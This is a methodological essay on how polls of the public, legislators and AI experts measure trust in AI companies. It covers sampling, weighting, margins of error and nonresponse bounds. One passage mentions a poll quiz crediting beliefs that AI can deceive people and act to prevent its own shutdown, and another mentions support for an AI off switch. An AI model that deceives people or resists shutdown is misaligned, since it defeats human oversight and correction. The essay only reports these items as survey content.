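Kennedy also conceded that opt-in polls can give similar results to probability polls when measuring the opinions of all adults, such as whether they approve of the president. Pew's 2023 report also noted that recent election polls were an exception to the rule that probability samples are more accurate. Kennedy's warnings were about young adults and rare behaviours or beliefs, where careless answers distort results most.

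By this standard, Anthropic's 15% is a borderline case, because it describes the whole population but is low enough for careless answers to matter. Suppose 8% of the sample was careless, as in Pew's test. If all of them said they trusted AI companies, the figure among everyone else would be 7.6%. If none of them did, it would be 16.3%. The same calculation gives a range of 13% to 22% for the federal government and 38% to 47% for independent experts.

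The ranges for AI companies and the federal government overlap, so the survey is weak evidence that Americans trust AI companies less than their government. The range for experts is far above both. That gap could be false only if the panel vastly overrepresented people who trust experts but not companies, and no comparison of opt-in and probability samples gives a reason to expect that.

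## Convenience samples in AI safety research

Most research on public opinion about AI uses samples more like Anthropic's than Pew's. Dreksler and colleagues looked at how 112 studies of opinion on AI recruited respondents. They found that 18% used probability samples, 39% used online samples with quotas or weights, and 43% used online samples with neither.

Research on AI safety and governance follows the same pattern. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked the public and AI researchers whether AI could come to have experiences of its own, such as seeing or feeling pain. The Sentience Institute, a think tank, has run the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey since 2021. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports the latest published results, from late 2024. The institute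 ran another wave in 2025 (Pauketat, 2026, *2025 End of Year Summary*). Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, tracks worry about AI in its Pulse survey.

Advocacy groups also commission polls. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, paid for Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). *AI Toplines* (2026) reports the results of a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which wants public oversight of AI. Companies run surveys too. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a survey of AI assistant users that Zou conducted while working for a firm called Profound.

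| Survey | Respondents | Quotas or weights | Sponsor or author's employer | A headline claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, May 2024 | 825 US adults from Prolific; 582 AI researchers | Quotas for sex, age, ethnicity and party (public only) | Universities and the Centre for the Governance of AI | Both groups think AI with subjective experience is more likely than not by 2100 |
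| Pauketat and colleagues, November–December 2024 | 1,099 US adults from Ipsos and other commercial panels; 1,510 from Prolific | Weights for age, sex and race or ethnicity; also region, education and income in the Ipsos sample | Sentience Institute | 66% (Ipsos) or 57% (Prolific) support a ban on developing sentient AI |
| Rethink Priorities, February–April 2025 | About 5,600 US adults | Adjusted for age, sex, income, race, education, state, region and party | Rethink Priorities | Worry about AI has risen since 2023 |
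| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults, reached by text message and through a panel | Weights, variables not named | Future of Life Institute | Nearly three-quarters support slow, heavily regulated development |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters from web panels | Weights for gender, race, education, age, 2024 vote and attention checks | AI Policy Institute | 86% want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI |
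| Zou, June 2026 | 1,999 US users of AI assistants from Prolific | Weights for age and education, and for industry in some results | Profound | People who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT trust Claude more |

### Checking the headlines

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues call their public sample "nationally representative", and Bryson Gillette says that "all respondents were randomly selected", but neither phrase shows that the survey used a probability sample. Picking people at random from a panel of volunteers still leaves out everyone who never volunteered. Texting a random selection of phone numbers from a nearly complete list would be better, but Bryson Gillette doesn't say what list it used or how many respondents came from it.

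The two advocacy polls also calculate their margins of error differently. Bryson Gillette reports 2.2 points, the margin for a simple random sample of 2,000, so it apparently did not adjust for weighting. The AI Policy Institute reports 4.2 points for 1,007 people, whereas a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 3.1. That implies a design effect of about 1.85 and an effective sample size of about 540. The institute's larger margin is more realistic, but neither margin accounts for bias.

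Sampling bias is unlikely to overturn the AI Policy Institute's main finding. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of likely voters want a guaranteed off switch. The poll would have to be wrong by more than 36 points for the true figure to be below half, and even the errors Pew found in opt-in samples' answers about government benefits were only about 16 points. A probability panel also supports the institute's broader claim that voters in both parties want stronger rules. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans.

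The content of the questions is a greater concern. Few people would object to an off switch in principle, so the 86% is weak evidence of how many would accept the drawbacks of requiring one. The AI Policy Institute made respondents choose between policies in its central questions, so it probably counted some people with no opinion as supporters of mandatory standards. Bryson Gillette's respondents first read that many AI researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI quickly, perhaps within weeks, which may have made them more cautious.

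Question wording can matter more than the choice of panel. In the AIMS survey, 57% of Prolific users supported a ban on developing sentient AI. Six months earlier, only 31% of Prolific users in the subjective experience survey agreed with a government ban on AI that has subjective experience, and 41% disagreed. Part of the 26-point gap arises because AIMS excludes people with no opinion. Excluding everyone who took neither side in the subjective experience survey raises support there from 31% to 43%. The remaining gap between the two Prolific samples is 14 points, compared with 9 points between the Prolific and Ipsos samples that answered the same AIMS question.

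Advocacy polls are also used to make claims about who holds an opinion. Bryson Gillette gave respondents a quiz on what AI can already do and found that high scorers were the most worried. For example, 79% of them considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. But respondents earned points for believing that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. Someone who fears AI is more likely to believe both, so the quiz partly measures worry. With 16 points available, those two items can't explain the whole difference, but they could move people from one category to another.

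People who *said* they had advanced knowledge of AI held views closer to those of low scorers. Among them, 46% supported unrestricted development, yet heavy regulation was one of the three approaches they supported most. Some may be enthusiasts who also want rules, but careless respondents who claim expertise and agree with everything would produce the same results.

### What "representative sample" means on Prolific

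Prolific is a website where people sign up to take part in research for payment. Its "Representative Sample" option sets quotas for sex, age, ethnicity and, in some studies, political affiliation, but the people who fill those quotas are still volunteers.

Pauketat and colleagues tested what this option delivers by running the AIMS questionnaire on both Prolific and the commercial panels that AIMS normally uses. The Prolific sample matched the census on sex and came close on age, but differed on other traits:

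| Trait | Census | Ipsos sample | Prolific sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not finish high school | 8% | 10% | 1% |
| Hispanic | 19% | 18% | 8% |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 39% | 47% | 6% |
| No religion, agnostic or atheist | – | 22% | 36% |
| Has had a conversation with a robot or AI | – | 29% | 64% |
| Uses AI at work | – | 19% | 31% |

A sample can misrepresent a trait even when there is a quota for it. Hispanic respondents were underrepresented, perhaps because Prolific uses simplified ethnic categories. Prolific users were also more than twice as likely to have talked to an AI, which is a more serious problem for surveys about AI, and no quota corrects for it.

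The Prolific and nationally representative samples gave significantly different answers to 82% of the questions, even after weighting. Prolific users saw AI as less of a threat and had less moral concern for it. Pauketat and colleagues conclude that Prolific can't readily replace a nationally representative sample for this kind of research.

Their comparison doesn't prove that the Ipsos figures are right, because the Ipsos sample is also a convenience sample. It came from commercial panels, including iSay, Dynata and Disqo, and the researchers call it nationally representative because it matches the census on six traits. Its members scored higher than Prolific's on all six main attitude scales, including those for AI's welfare and for the threat from AI, and 17% of them believed that sentient AI already exists, compared with 11% on Prolific. People who agree with almost any statement could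 have caused some of this, but Ipsos respondents also reported fewer experiences with AI, which such people wouldn't do. Only a probability sample that answered the same questions could show whether 57% or 66% is closer to the truth.

### How researchers correct a convenience sample

Raking is the simplest correction, but researchers have several others.

Matching selects which respondents to keep. The pollster starts with a target list that resembles the population, often taken from a large government survey. For each person on the list, the pollster finds the respondent most similar in age, education and other recorded traits, then drops the unmatched respondents and weights the rest to remove remaining differences. *Worth Weighting?* (Miratrix, Sekhon and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical case in which a firm recruits 1,400 people, drops 400 from the most over-represented groups and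 delivers the remaining 1,000. YouGov uses a step of this kind.

**Multilevel regression with poststratification** keeps everyone and adjusts the estimate instead. The researcher divides the population into cells, such as women under 30 with a degree who voted for Harris, and estimates the opinion in each one. The national estimate is the average of the cells, each counted according to its share of the population:

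$$\hat p = \sum_j \frac{N_j}{N}\,\hat p_j$$

$N_j$ is the number of people in cell *j*, $N$ is the total population, and $\hat p_j$ is the estimated share of people in the cell who trust AI companies. Unlike raking, this method corrects for combinations of traits as well as each trait separately. But the number of cells grows quickly as traits are added, and many will contain few respondents or none.

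The regression deals with thin cells by borrowing information from similar ones. Suppose a sample includes only ten non-graduates under 50, three of whom trust AI companies. Their own answers suggest 30%. But if young people and non-graduates are both less trusting in the rest of the sample, the model might predict 20% for this cell. In simplified form, the regression combines the two figures like this:

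$$\hat p_j = \frac{n_j}{n_j+k}\,\bar y_j + \frac{k}{n_j+k}\,m_j$$

The cell has $n_j$ respondents, of whom a share $\bar y_j$ trust AI companies, and $m_j$ is the model's prediction. *k* is estimated from the data and is larger when people in similar cells tend to have similar opinions. If *k* is 10, the estimate is 25%. With 100 respondents in the cell and the same percentages, it would be 29%, because respondents' own answers get more weight when there are more of them. Elsey and Moss used this method for Rethink Priorities in June 2023 to correct the answers of 2,407 people from Prolific.

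A probability reference sample lets researchers correct for traits that the census doesn't record. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (Arletti, Tanturri and Paccagnella, 2025) explains the procedure. Researchers combine the convenience sample with a smaller probability sample and fit a regression that uses each person's traits to predict their chance of being in the convenience sample. They then weight each convenience respondent by one divided by that chance. If people who use chatbots every day are four times as likely to join as people who never do, each daily user counts a quarter as much as each person who never does. This works only if both surveys asked about chatbot use in the same way.

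The corrected estimate also depends on choosing the right population. Zou wanted to describe people who use AI assistants, so weighting the sample to match all adults would have given too much influence to groups that rarely use AI. Zou instead multiplied the number of adults in each age and education group by that group's rate of AI use in Pew's surveys, and weighted the sample to match the result. For example, if half of adults are under 50, and 60% of them use AI compared with 30% of older adults, two-thirds of AI users are under 50. The design effect was only 1.1, or 1.5 with an extra adjustment for industry.

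AI users are the right population for Zou's survey, but its sample may not represent them. In the survey, 34% of AI users had used Claude in the past month. In Pew's February survey, 6% of adults used Claude and 49% used chatbots, so about 12% of chatbot users used Claude. Claude's use may have grown in the four months between the surveys, and the questions differed, but a nearly threefold gap suggests that Prolific, which supplied Zou's sample, attracts unusually keen users. Of the 592 people in Zou's survey who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT on trust, 59% ranked Claude higher, but this result may not apply to more casual users.

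### The assumption behind the corrections

Like the weights of a probability panel, all these methods assume that people who join the sample have the same opinions as people in the same cell who don't. This is especially doubtful for opinions about technology, because joining an online panel requires using technology. Two 60-year-old women without degrees who voted for the same candidate belong to the same cell, but if one takes paid online surveys and the other avoids computers when possible, the first is probably more comfortable with AI. If the sample contains only women like her, weighting can't recover the others' opinions.

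More detailed cells would help if they captured what makes joiners different. Pauketat and colleagues checked whether age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI could account for the gaps between the Ipsos and Prolific samples. These traits explained only 4% of the gap in moral concern. Prolific users felt less threatened by AI than Ipsos respondents, although given their traits they should have felt more threatened. Adjusting for the traits would therefore have widened that gap, by about 40%.

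### A test of corrected estimates

The best-known evidence for correcting convenience samples comes from *Non-Representative Surveys*, by Goel, Obeng and Rothschild. In July 2014 they asked 1,017 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, 49 questions on social and political issues. The respondents were disproportionately young, male, white, educated and liberal. The researchers took the questions from Pew's telephone polls and the General Social Survey, which interviews a random sample of Americans in person, and compared the results with those surveys.

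The researchers corrected the answers with a regression and poststratification on sex, age, race or ethnicity, education, party, ideology and past vote. Combining these variables produced 53,760 cells, at least 98% of which had no respondents.

| Comparison | Median difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, uncorrected, against the high-quality surveys | 9.1 |
| Mechanical Turk after raking | 8.7 |
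| Mechanical Turk after regression and poststratification | 7.4 |
| General Social Survey against Pew | 8.6 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that non-representative surveys are a promising way to get fast, cheap and "(mostly) accurate" results. They argue that the corrected poll differed from the two high-quality surveys about as much as those surveys differed from each other. The correction also removed the largest errors, which exceeded 30 points.

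The comparison with the last row makes the cheap Mechanical Turk poll look better than it should. Some of the 8.6-point difference between the General Social Survey and Pew arose because they worded their questions differently. The Mechanical Turk poll mostly avoided this problem by taking its questions from those surveys. The 8.6-point figure is also based on only 12 questions. On the six questions that all three surveys asked, the corrected Mechanical Turk poll differed from Pew by 5.8 points, and the General Social Survey differed from Pew by 5.5. This comparison is fairer and still a good result for the cheap poll.

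If a poll found that 65% of Americans lack confidence in AI companies, a typical difference of 7 points wouldn't change the conclusion that most do. It would matter a great deal when comparing the 15% who trust AI companies with the 20% who trust the federal government, which are only 5 points apart. Adding respondents doesn't solve the problem, because the accuracy of the Mechanical Turk estimates stopped improving well before the sample reached 1,000.

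The correction worked less well for small groups. The median difference was 8.6 points for groups defined by one trait, such as men, and 10.8 for groups defined by two, such as men aged 18 to 24. Goel and colleagues also doubt that any statistical method could estimate the whole population's internet use from an online opt-in poll. Use of AI assistants is similarly hard to measure this way, and trust in the companies that make them might be too.

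### Experiments on convenience samples

Convenience samples are more useful for experiments, in which researchers show randomly chosen groups different texts and compare the answers. If too many respondents like AI, both groups contain too many of them, and much of the bias cancels when the researcher subtracts one result from the other. The difference is a valid estimate of the effect on the people in the sample. Whether it also applies to the population depends on how the effect varies. Miratrix and colleagues give the bias as

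$$\text{bias} = \text{Cov}\!\left(\frac{\pi_i}{\bar\pi},\, \Delta_i\right)$$

where $\pi_i$ is person *i*'s chance of being in the sample, $\bar\pi$ is the average chance and $\Delta_i$ is the effect on that person. The bias is zero if the text affects everyone equally, or if its effect is unrelated to the chance of taking part.

Suppose that reading about an accident at an AI company lowers trust by 2 points among heavy AI users and by 10 points among everyone else. Heavy users make up 20% of the population but 60% of the sample. The estimated average fall would be 5.2 points, when the true average is 8.4. The researcher would correctly conclude that the story reduces trust but would underestimate the size of the fall. The estimate could have the wrong sign only if the story raised trust in one group and lowered it in the other.

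Miratrix and colleagues also looked for such bias in real data. They took 92 experiments on American party politics from seven YouGov surveys and calculated each effect with and without YouGov's weights. They found no evidence that the two sets of estimates differed by more than chance. Weighting raised standard errors by 32% on average, so a weighted experiment would need about 74% more respondents to match the precision of an unweighted one. Of the 92 effects, 65 were statistically significant without weights and 52 with them.

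Researchers can test whether a text affects its readers in two stages. They first analyse the full unweighted sample to find out whether the text has any effect. If it does, they estimate the effect again with weights. A large difference between the two estimates is a sign that the text affects some people more than others, and a reason to examine the weights carefully. Researchers should commit to this plan before seeing the data so that they don't choose whichever result looks better.

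Each experiment had between 145 and 504 respondents, so a moderate difference in any one of them could have gone unnoticed. Comparing weighted and unweighted results from the same panel also can't reveal bias that the weights don't correct. Repeating the experiments on a probability panel would be a stronger test. Miratrix and colleagues recommend their approach for broadly representative samples from firms such as YouGov, and consider it "rather tenuous" to generalise to a population from cheaper convenience samples such as those from Mechanical Turk.

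Experiments about AI companies may generalise less well than experiments about political parties because fewer people recognise the companies' names. In Zou's sample of AI users, 79% had heard of Claude, compared with 51% of adults in Verasight's June poll. If Claude's name affected only people who knew it, its average effect would be about one and a half times as large in Zou's sample as in Verasight's.

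Tests of campaign messages face the same problem. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI risks on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Ranking messages requires less precision than estimating a percentage, so the overall order could well hold in the wider population. The claim about every demographic group is weaker because each group contains far fewer people. Pauketat and colleagues warn that a message may persuade people on Prolific but work less well on the public, since Prolific has unusually many non-religious people and vegetarians.

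### The case for cheap polls

The best argument for cheap polls is that without them there would often be no poll at all. Goel and colleagues found 1,000 respondents in two and a half hours and paid about 3 cents per question per person, compared with about $3 for the General Social Survey. Arletti and colleagues cite more recent figures of $10 for an online interview and $192 for one in person. At the lower prices, a small research group can test ten wordings of a question about a developer's safety claim, discard the ones that people misunderstand, and repeat the survey after an accident. Goel and colleagues argue that a cheap poll only needs to be accurate enough for the people who will use it, even if an expensive one would be more accurate.

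Convenience samples' speed advantage has shrunk since 2014. Goel and colleagues compared their poll with telephone and face-to-face surveys, but Pew's online probability panel can also finish a survey in a week. Their lower cost is still a strong reason to use convenience samples for experiments and for testing questions. It is a weaker reason when a campaign will quote a single percentage to lawmakers, because a wrong figure can do more harm than no figure. AAPOR, as quoted by Arletti and colleagues, advised researchers to avoid opt-in panels when accurate population values are a key objective.

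Cheap polls can also track changes, since a bias that stays the same cancels out. Rethink Priorities found that worry about AI rose between 2023 and 2025. A randomly chosen American in 2025 had a 57% to 59% chance of being more worried than one chosen in 2023, where 50% would mean no change. Between mid-2024 and early 2025 the figure was 51%, so worry had almost stopped rising. But Rethink Priorities used Prolific in June 2023 and didn't name the source of its respondents in its report on the 2025 results. If it switched panels, the switch could explain some of the rise since 2023.

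Changing survey panels can produce a misleading trend, as the AIMS survey shows. On its usual commercial panels, support for banning sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. If the Sentience Institute had switched to Prolific in 2024, it would have reported a fall to 57%. Comparing trust figures across panels carries the same risk. The Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety* reported that 23% of US adults trusted AI companies in 2023, and Anthropic found 15% in late 2025, but the questions and panels differed, so we can't conclude from these figures that trust fell. A pollster who has to change panels can avoid this problem by asking the same questions on both panels once, as the Sentience Institute did, and measuring the gap.

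## Surveys of policymakers and experts

Policymakers decide which rules AI developers must follow, but a household panel can't measure their opinions because it contains almost none of them. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, emailed all 7,355 state legislators in the United States in December 2021. The country has about 270 million adults, so a panel of 10,000 randomly recruited adults, such as Pew's, would include an average of 0.3 state legislators. Pollsters therefore have to contact officials directly, and many officials decline or leave the survey to their staff.

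Officials are easier to survey than the public in one respect, because their names, parties, committees and years of service are on record. A pollster can therefore build a complete sampling frame, check how the people who replied differ from those who didn't, and set exact weighting targets. For example, in *Deliberative Democracy Polling* (2026), which is not about AI, the commercial pollster Savanta weighted the answers of 100 members of the UK parliament (MPs) by party, region, age, length of service and how marginal their seats were.

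### The margin of error in a small legislature

The usual margin of error is too large when the sample makes up much of the population, because fewer people are left whose answers are unknown. The finite population correction reduces it:

$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

Here *N* is the population size and *n* is the number of replies. Suppose 150 members of a legislature of 535, the size of the US Congress, answer a question about AI companies. With *p* at one half, the ordinary margin is 8.0 points. The correction multiplies it by 0.85, which gives 6.8 points. If all 535 replied, the margin would be zero.

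The 385 members who didn't reply add more uncertainty than this margin covers. If 60% of the 150 who replied lack confidence in AI companies but only 40% of the others do, the true figure is 46%. The poll's figure is then 14 points too high, twice its margin of error, and wrongly shows a majority. With no assumption about the members who didn't reply, the true figure could be anywhere from 17% to 89%. The formula also treats the 150 as a random sample, but if the pollster invited every member, the respondents selected themselves.

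The table uses three real surveys of legislators as examples. Jacobson and colleagues received 129 replies. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports an anonymous poll that 40 of Ohio's 132 legislators answered in March 2026. For Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), the polling company Yonder surveyed 102 of the 650 MPs early in 2026. The last column gives the error that would result if the members who didn't take part differed from those who did by 10 points.

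| Survey | Members who answered | Ordinary margin | Corrected margin | Error from a 10-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 28% | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| Ohio legislators (Axios) | 30% | 15.5 | 13.0 | 7.0 |
| MPs (Teneo) | 16% | 9.7 | 8.9 | 8.4 |
| State legislators (Jacobson and colleagues) | 2% | 8.6 | 8.6 | 9.8 |

### State legislators

Jacobson and colleagues call their sample "fairly representative", and on several traits it was. Members of lower chambers made up 71% of the sample and 73% of all state legislators, while women made up 32% and 31%. Respondents had been in office for an average of 5.5 years, compared with 6.1 for all state legislators. But Republicans were 65% of the sample and 54% of the population, so they were about 1.6 times as likely as Democrats to reply. No one from California or Texas took part. The main comparison also leaves out committee membership,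 which is public and probably related to interest in AI.

The party imbalance is easy to correct. In the sample, 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans chose formal government regulation of AI. Overall support is 48% when the parties are weighted by their share of the sample, and 51%, a bare majority, when they are weighted by their true share. A 3-point difference means little with 129 replies, however. Other selection effects could also remain, for example if legislators who already cared about AI were more willing to reply.

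It's also unclear whose opinions these are. The first question allowed staff as well as legislators to take part, and the researchers count 129 participating "legislative offices". An aide may know the legislator's position on a bill but have to guess how much the legislator trusts a company.

Two questions came close to measuring trust in companies. In one, legislators could choose industry self-regulation as an alternative to government oversight, and 8% of Republicans and apparently no Democrats did. In the other, legislators ranked seven groups by how important it is to listen to them on AI policy. Republicans ranked private companies one standard deviation higher than Democrats did. But a legislator may listen to a company because it has information or employs constituents, without believing what it says. The answers also predate the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

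The Ohio poll is more recent but asked about using and regulating AI. Among Democrats, 73% wanted federal regulation, compared with 28% of Republicans. The published percentages are consistent with 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so these figures represent 11 and 7 people. Chance is still unlikely to explain the gap, but the finding that 3% of respondents think AI should be avoided is based on one legislator's answer.

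### Members of parliament and local officials

Teneo, a consultancy that advises companies on communications, reports that MPs share the public's concern about safety, but the two groups answered different questions. The public chose the most important drawback of AI, and 47% picked one of two safety concerns. MPs chose the argument against AI that would be "most persuasive to MPs", and 59% picked one of the same two. An MP who worries mainly about jobs could still think that fraud would persuade more colleagues. The 59% measures MPs' guesses about each other, so the 12-point gap can't show which group worries more about safety.

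Teneo's breakdown by party includes 72 Labour and 21 Conservative MPs. That leaves at most nine from all other parties, which won 18% of the seats in 2024. Weights like Savanta's could restore the smaller parties' share, but each of those nine MPs would then count about twice.

YouGov polled more than 100 MPs for Appraise, a network of AI policy professionals, about their trust in uses of AI rather than in its developers (Carter, *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do*). Their trust varied greatly with the use, and 67% were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content. In an earlier Appraise poll, *MP survey 2023* (2023), 44% of MPs were optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. Questions about a particular developer would therefore need a "don't know" option for MPs, as they do for the public.

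Local officials are far more numerous, so researchers can get larger samples. CivicPulse, a non-profit research organisation, specialises in surveying them. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of elected county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Most expected AI to bring more surveillance (83%) and more misinformation (69%) over the coming decades. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Polarization in America*, CivicPulse surveyed 1,399 local officials in autumn 2025, this time including school board leaders. It asked about AI as one of several tools for reaching residents. CivicPulse's *Polarization in America* (2026) reports that officials agreed less about the value of AI than about the value of online calendars, which 80% supported.

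The term "local officials" can cover very different people. *Artificial Intelligence in Local Government*, from ICMA, an association of city and county managers, reports 635 responses from 2024, the vast majority from chief administrators and their assistants. These are usually appointed professionals, who may buy AI products but don't vote on laws. Croce and Siddiki's *What Municipalities Really Want* surveyed 52 municipal leaders in New York State, many from rural towns and villages. The 109 public-sector leaders in Grace's *AI at the Local Level* (2026) answered a survey by Tyler Technologies, which sells software to governments. Pooling these surveys would increase the number of respondents, but the combined sample would not represent any identifiable population.

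None of these surveys gives a figure for how far officials trust AI developers. Neither polls of the public nor officials' support for regulation can substitute for one.

### Pew's sample of AI experts

In Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 55% of AI experts and 59% of the public had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

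Experts are harder to sample than legislators because nobody has a list of them. Pew built one from the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. The conferences covered technical research, business, ethics and government. Pew removed people who lived outside the United States, identified 8,377 who might qualify, and found email addresses for 7,933. The first 600 invitations brought very few responses, so Pew waited for the academic year to begin and rewrote the invitation. It then offered a $25 gift card to a random half of another 400 people and, after seeing the results, offered it to everyone. 1,013 experts responded, or about 13% of those with an address.

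Pew Research Center did not weight the answers and says they represent only the experts who responded. Brian Kennedy, a senior researcher at Pew, told Gramlich that no definitive source describes the makeup of the field, so Pew can't be certain that the sample represents every part of it appropriately. The same problem affects any survey of AI researchers, including the 2024 one on subjective experience in AI.

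Whether "most experts" lack confidence in companies depends on how many of them work in industry. Sixty percent of those at colleges and universities lacked confidence, compared with 39% of those at private companies, so an equal split between the two groups would give 49.5%. The difference between the groups is better evidence than the overall 55%, though it could still mislead if, for example, critical academics were especially likely to reply.

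Pew reports a margin of sampling error of 3.1 points for the experts, although it invited everyone whose address it found rather than drawing a random sample.

### Pressing people who did not reply

NORC, which runs the AmeriSpeak panel, follows up with a random share of the households that don't respond at first. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, tried something similar in a 2012–2013 survey of experts. They asked four groups when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and what would follow. They received 170 responses from 549 invitations (31%).

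Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought such machines unlikely would ignore the survey. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, had refused to answer, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". They therefore picked 28 non-respondents at random from two of the groups and pressed them by personal email. Three replied, and two of them expected the machines earlier than most of their group had. The third gave a date earlier than the group's mean but 55 years later than its median for a 50% chance.

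The researchers found no support for their worry but warned that the sample was too small for a confident judgment. The result is very weak evidence, because only three of the 28 replied and committed sceptics like Dreyfus were probably the least likely to do so. Even if the three had been a perfect random sample and none had been a sceptic, as many as 63% of the non-respondents could have been sceptics.

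Müller and Bostrom's survey had a 65% response rate among people at conferences on artificial general intelligence that the two had organised or hosted, but only 10% among members of a Greek AI association. The conference group put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 24% on average, and the Greek group put it at 6%. The average for all respondents was 18%, but weighting each group by the number of people invited, to correct for the unequal response rates, lowers it to about 12%. This correction still assumes that the people who replied resembled the rest of their group.

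A follow-up can work well if most of the people selected eventually answer. In the legislature of 535, the pollster could choose 60 of the 385 non-respondents at random and arrange short interviews with them. If 50 agreed and 40% of them lacked confidence in AI companies, the combined estimate would be

$$\frac{150}{535}\times 60\% + \frac{385}{535}\times 40\% \approx 46\%$$

The 50 interviews count for 72% of the estimate because they represent everyone who ignored the first invitation.

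### Private answers and public positions

Officials have stronger reasons than most people to give a false answer. A legislator who has praised a developer in public, or hopes it will build a data centre in the district, may repeat their public position in a survey. Staff are even more likely to repeat that position because it may be the only one they know.

Anonymity weakens this motive, but it is hard to guarantee in a small legislature. In the Ohio results, the 7% of Democrats who favoured regulation by the states were evidently one person. A breakdown by chamber or committee could have let colleagues guess who it was. Anonymity also prevents the pollster from comparing respondents with non-respondents. It is better for an outside firm to know who replied, attach each member's party and seniority, and publish results only for large groups. Jacobson and colleagues similarly promised to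 release only aggregate answers and took each legislator's party from administrative records.

Interviews can show what an official meant by an answer, such as whether a legislator who distrusts a developer doubts its honesty or its ability to control its models. Pew interviewed 30 of the experts it surveyed for about half an hour each, and CivicPulse also followed up its 2025 survey with interviews. But the interviewer knows who is speaking, so an official may be more guarded than in a questionnaire. Pew's interviewees had all completed its survey, so the interviews can't show what non-respondents thought.

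Voting records cover every legislator, including those who don't answer surveys. Jacobson and colleagues compared their survey with the history of four state laws on AI. In the survey, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. Yet Colorado's 2021 law on insurers' use of AI passed on a party-line vote. Legislators' agreement with a general statement was a poor predictor of their votes on a bill that imposed duties on a particular industry.

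Votes can also be a misleading measure of trust. In 2019, Idaho's legislature voted unanimously to open the software that assesses defendants before trial to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets. A trade association of bail insurers, whose business the software threatened, was central to drafting the bill, so the vote may not reflect distrust of the software's makers. A researcher using a vote to check a survey answer about trust would also need to examine the hearings and find out who lobbied for the bill.

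## Testing a trust percentage against hidden selection

Nobody can check a published trust percentage against the truth, because there is no record of whether people who ignore surveys trust AI companies. Legislators who ignore a survey, by contrast, still have a voting record. In a sensitivity analysis, an analyst instead calculates how strong hidden selection would have to be to change the conclusion, and then judges whether selection that strong is plausible.

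Some evidence suggests that willingness to take part is related to opinions about AI. In June 2026, *Hybrid Panels* (Romberg, Gummer and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,201 German users of Prolific whether they would join a panel in which AI systems help members answer questions, or even answer for them. About 69% said they were likely to join, compared with 83% for an ordinary panel. The likely joiners averaged 3.63 on a scale of attitudes to AI, and the others averaged 3.13.

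The published test statistic implies that scores had a standard deviation of about 0.8, so the gap is large, at around 0.6 standard deviations. If attitudes followed a bell curve and 59% of likely joiners lacked confidence in AI companies, a gap of this size would mean that about 80% of the others lacked it. Likely joiners were also more often male and more right-leaning, but the two groups had similar levels of education, so weighting on education would not have removed the difference.

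People who dislike AI have an obvious reason to avoid a panel that uses it, a reason that doesn't apply to an ordinary survey. Romberg and colleagues also measured stated intentions, among people who had already signed up to Prolific. Their result makes hidden selection plausible but doesn't show how much of it there is in Pew's or Anthropic's surveys. The selection could even run in the opposite direction if people angry at AI companies are especially keen to tell a pollster.

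### The worst case

The most cautious check makes no assumption about the people who didn't respond. It calculates the result if none of them lacked confidence in AI companies, and again if all of them did. These limits are known as worst-case bounds, or Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. If a share *r* of people responded and a share *p* of the respondents lack confidence, the limits are

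$$\text{lowest} = rp \qquad \text{highest} = rp + (1-r)$$

The lowest and highest possible figures always differ by 1 − *r*, the share of people who didn't respond. Pew Research Center (2026) reported 59%, based on responses from 87% of the panelists it selected for the survey. The lowest possible figure is therefore 0.87 × 59%, or about 51%, and the highest is 13 points above that, or about 64%.

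A majority therefore seems to remain even if every panelist who skipped the survey was confident in AI companies. But this range describes only the panelists Pew selected, who had all already agreed to take surveys. For US adults in general, the cumulative response rate of 3% applies, and the range becomes 2% to 99%.

Both ranges are only illustrations, because they are calculated as if the 59% were an unweighted average. The 3% also reflects Pew's deliberate retirement of some panelists, so it exaggerates how many people refused. Correcting for this would still leave a wide range. Even if Pew had found the same 59% in its 2025 survey of newly sampled addresses, which had a 28% response rate, the range would be 17% to 89%.

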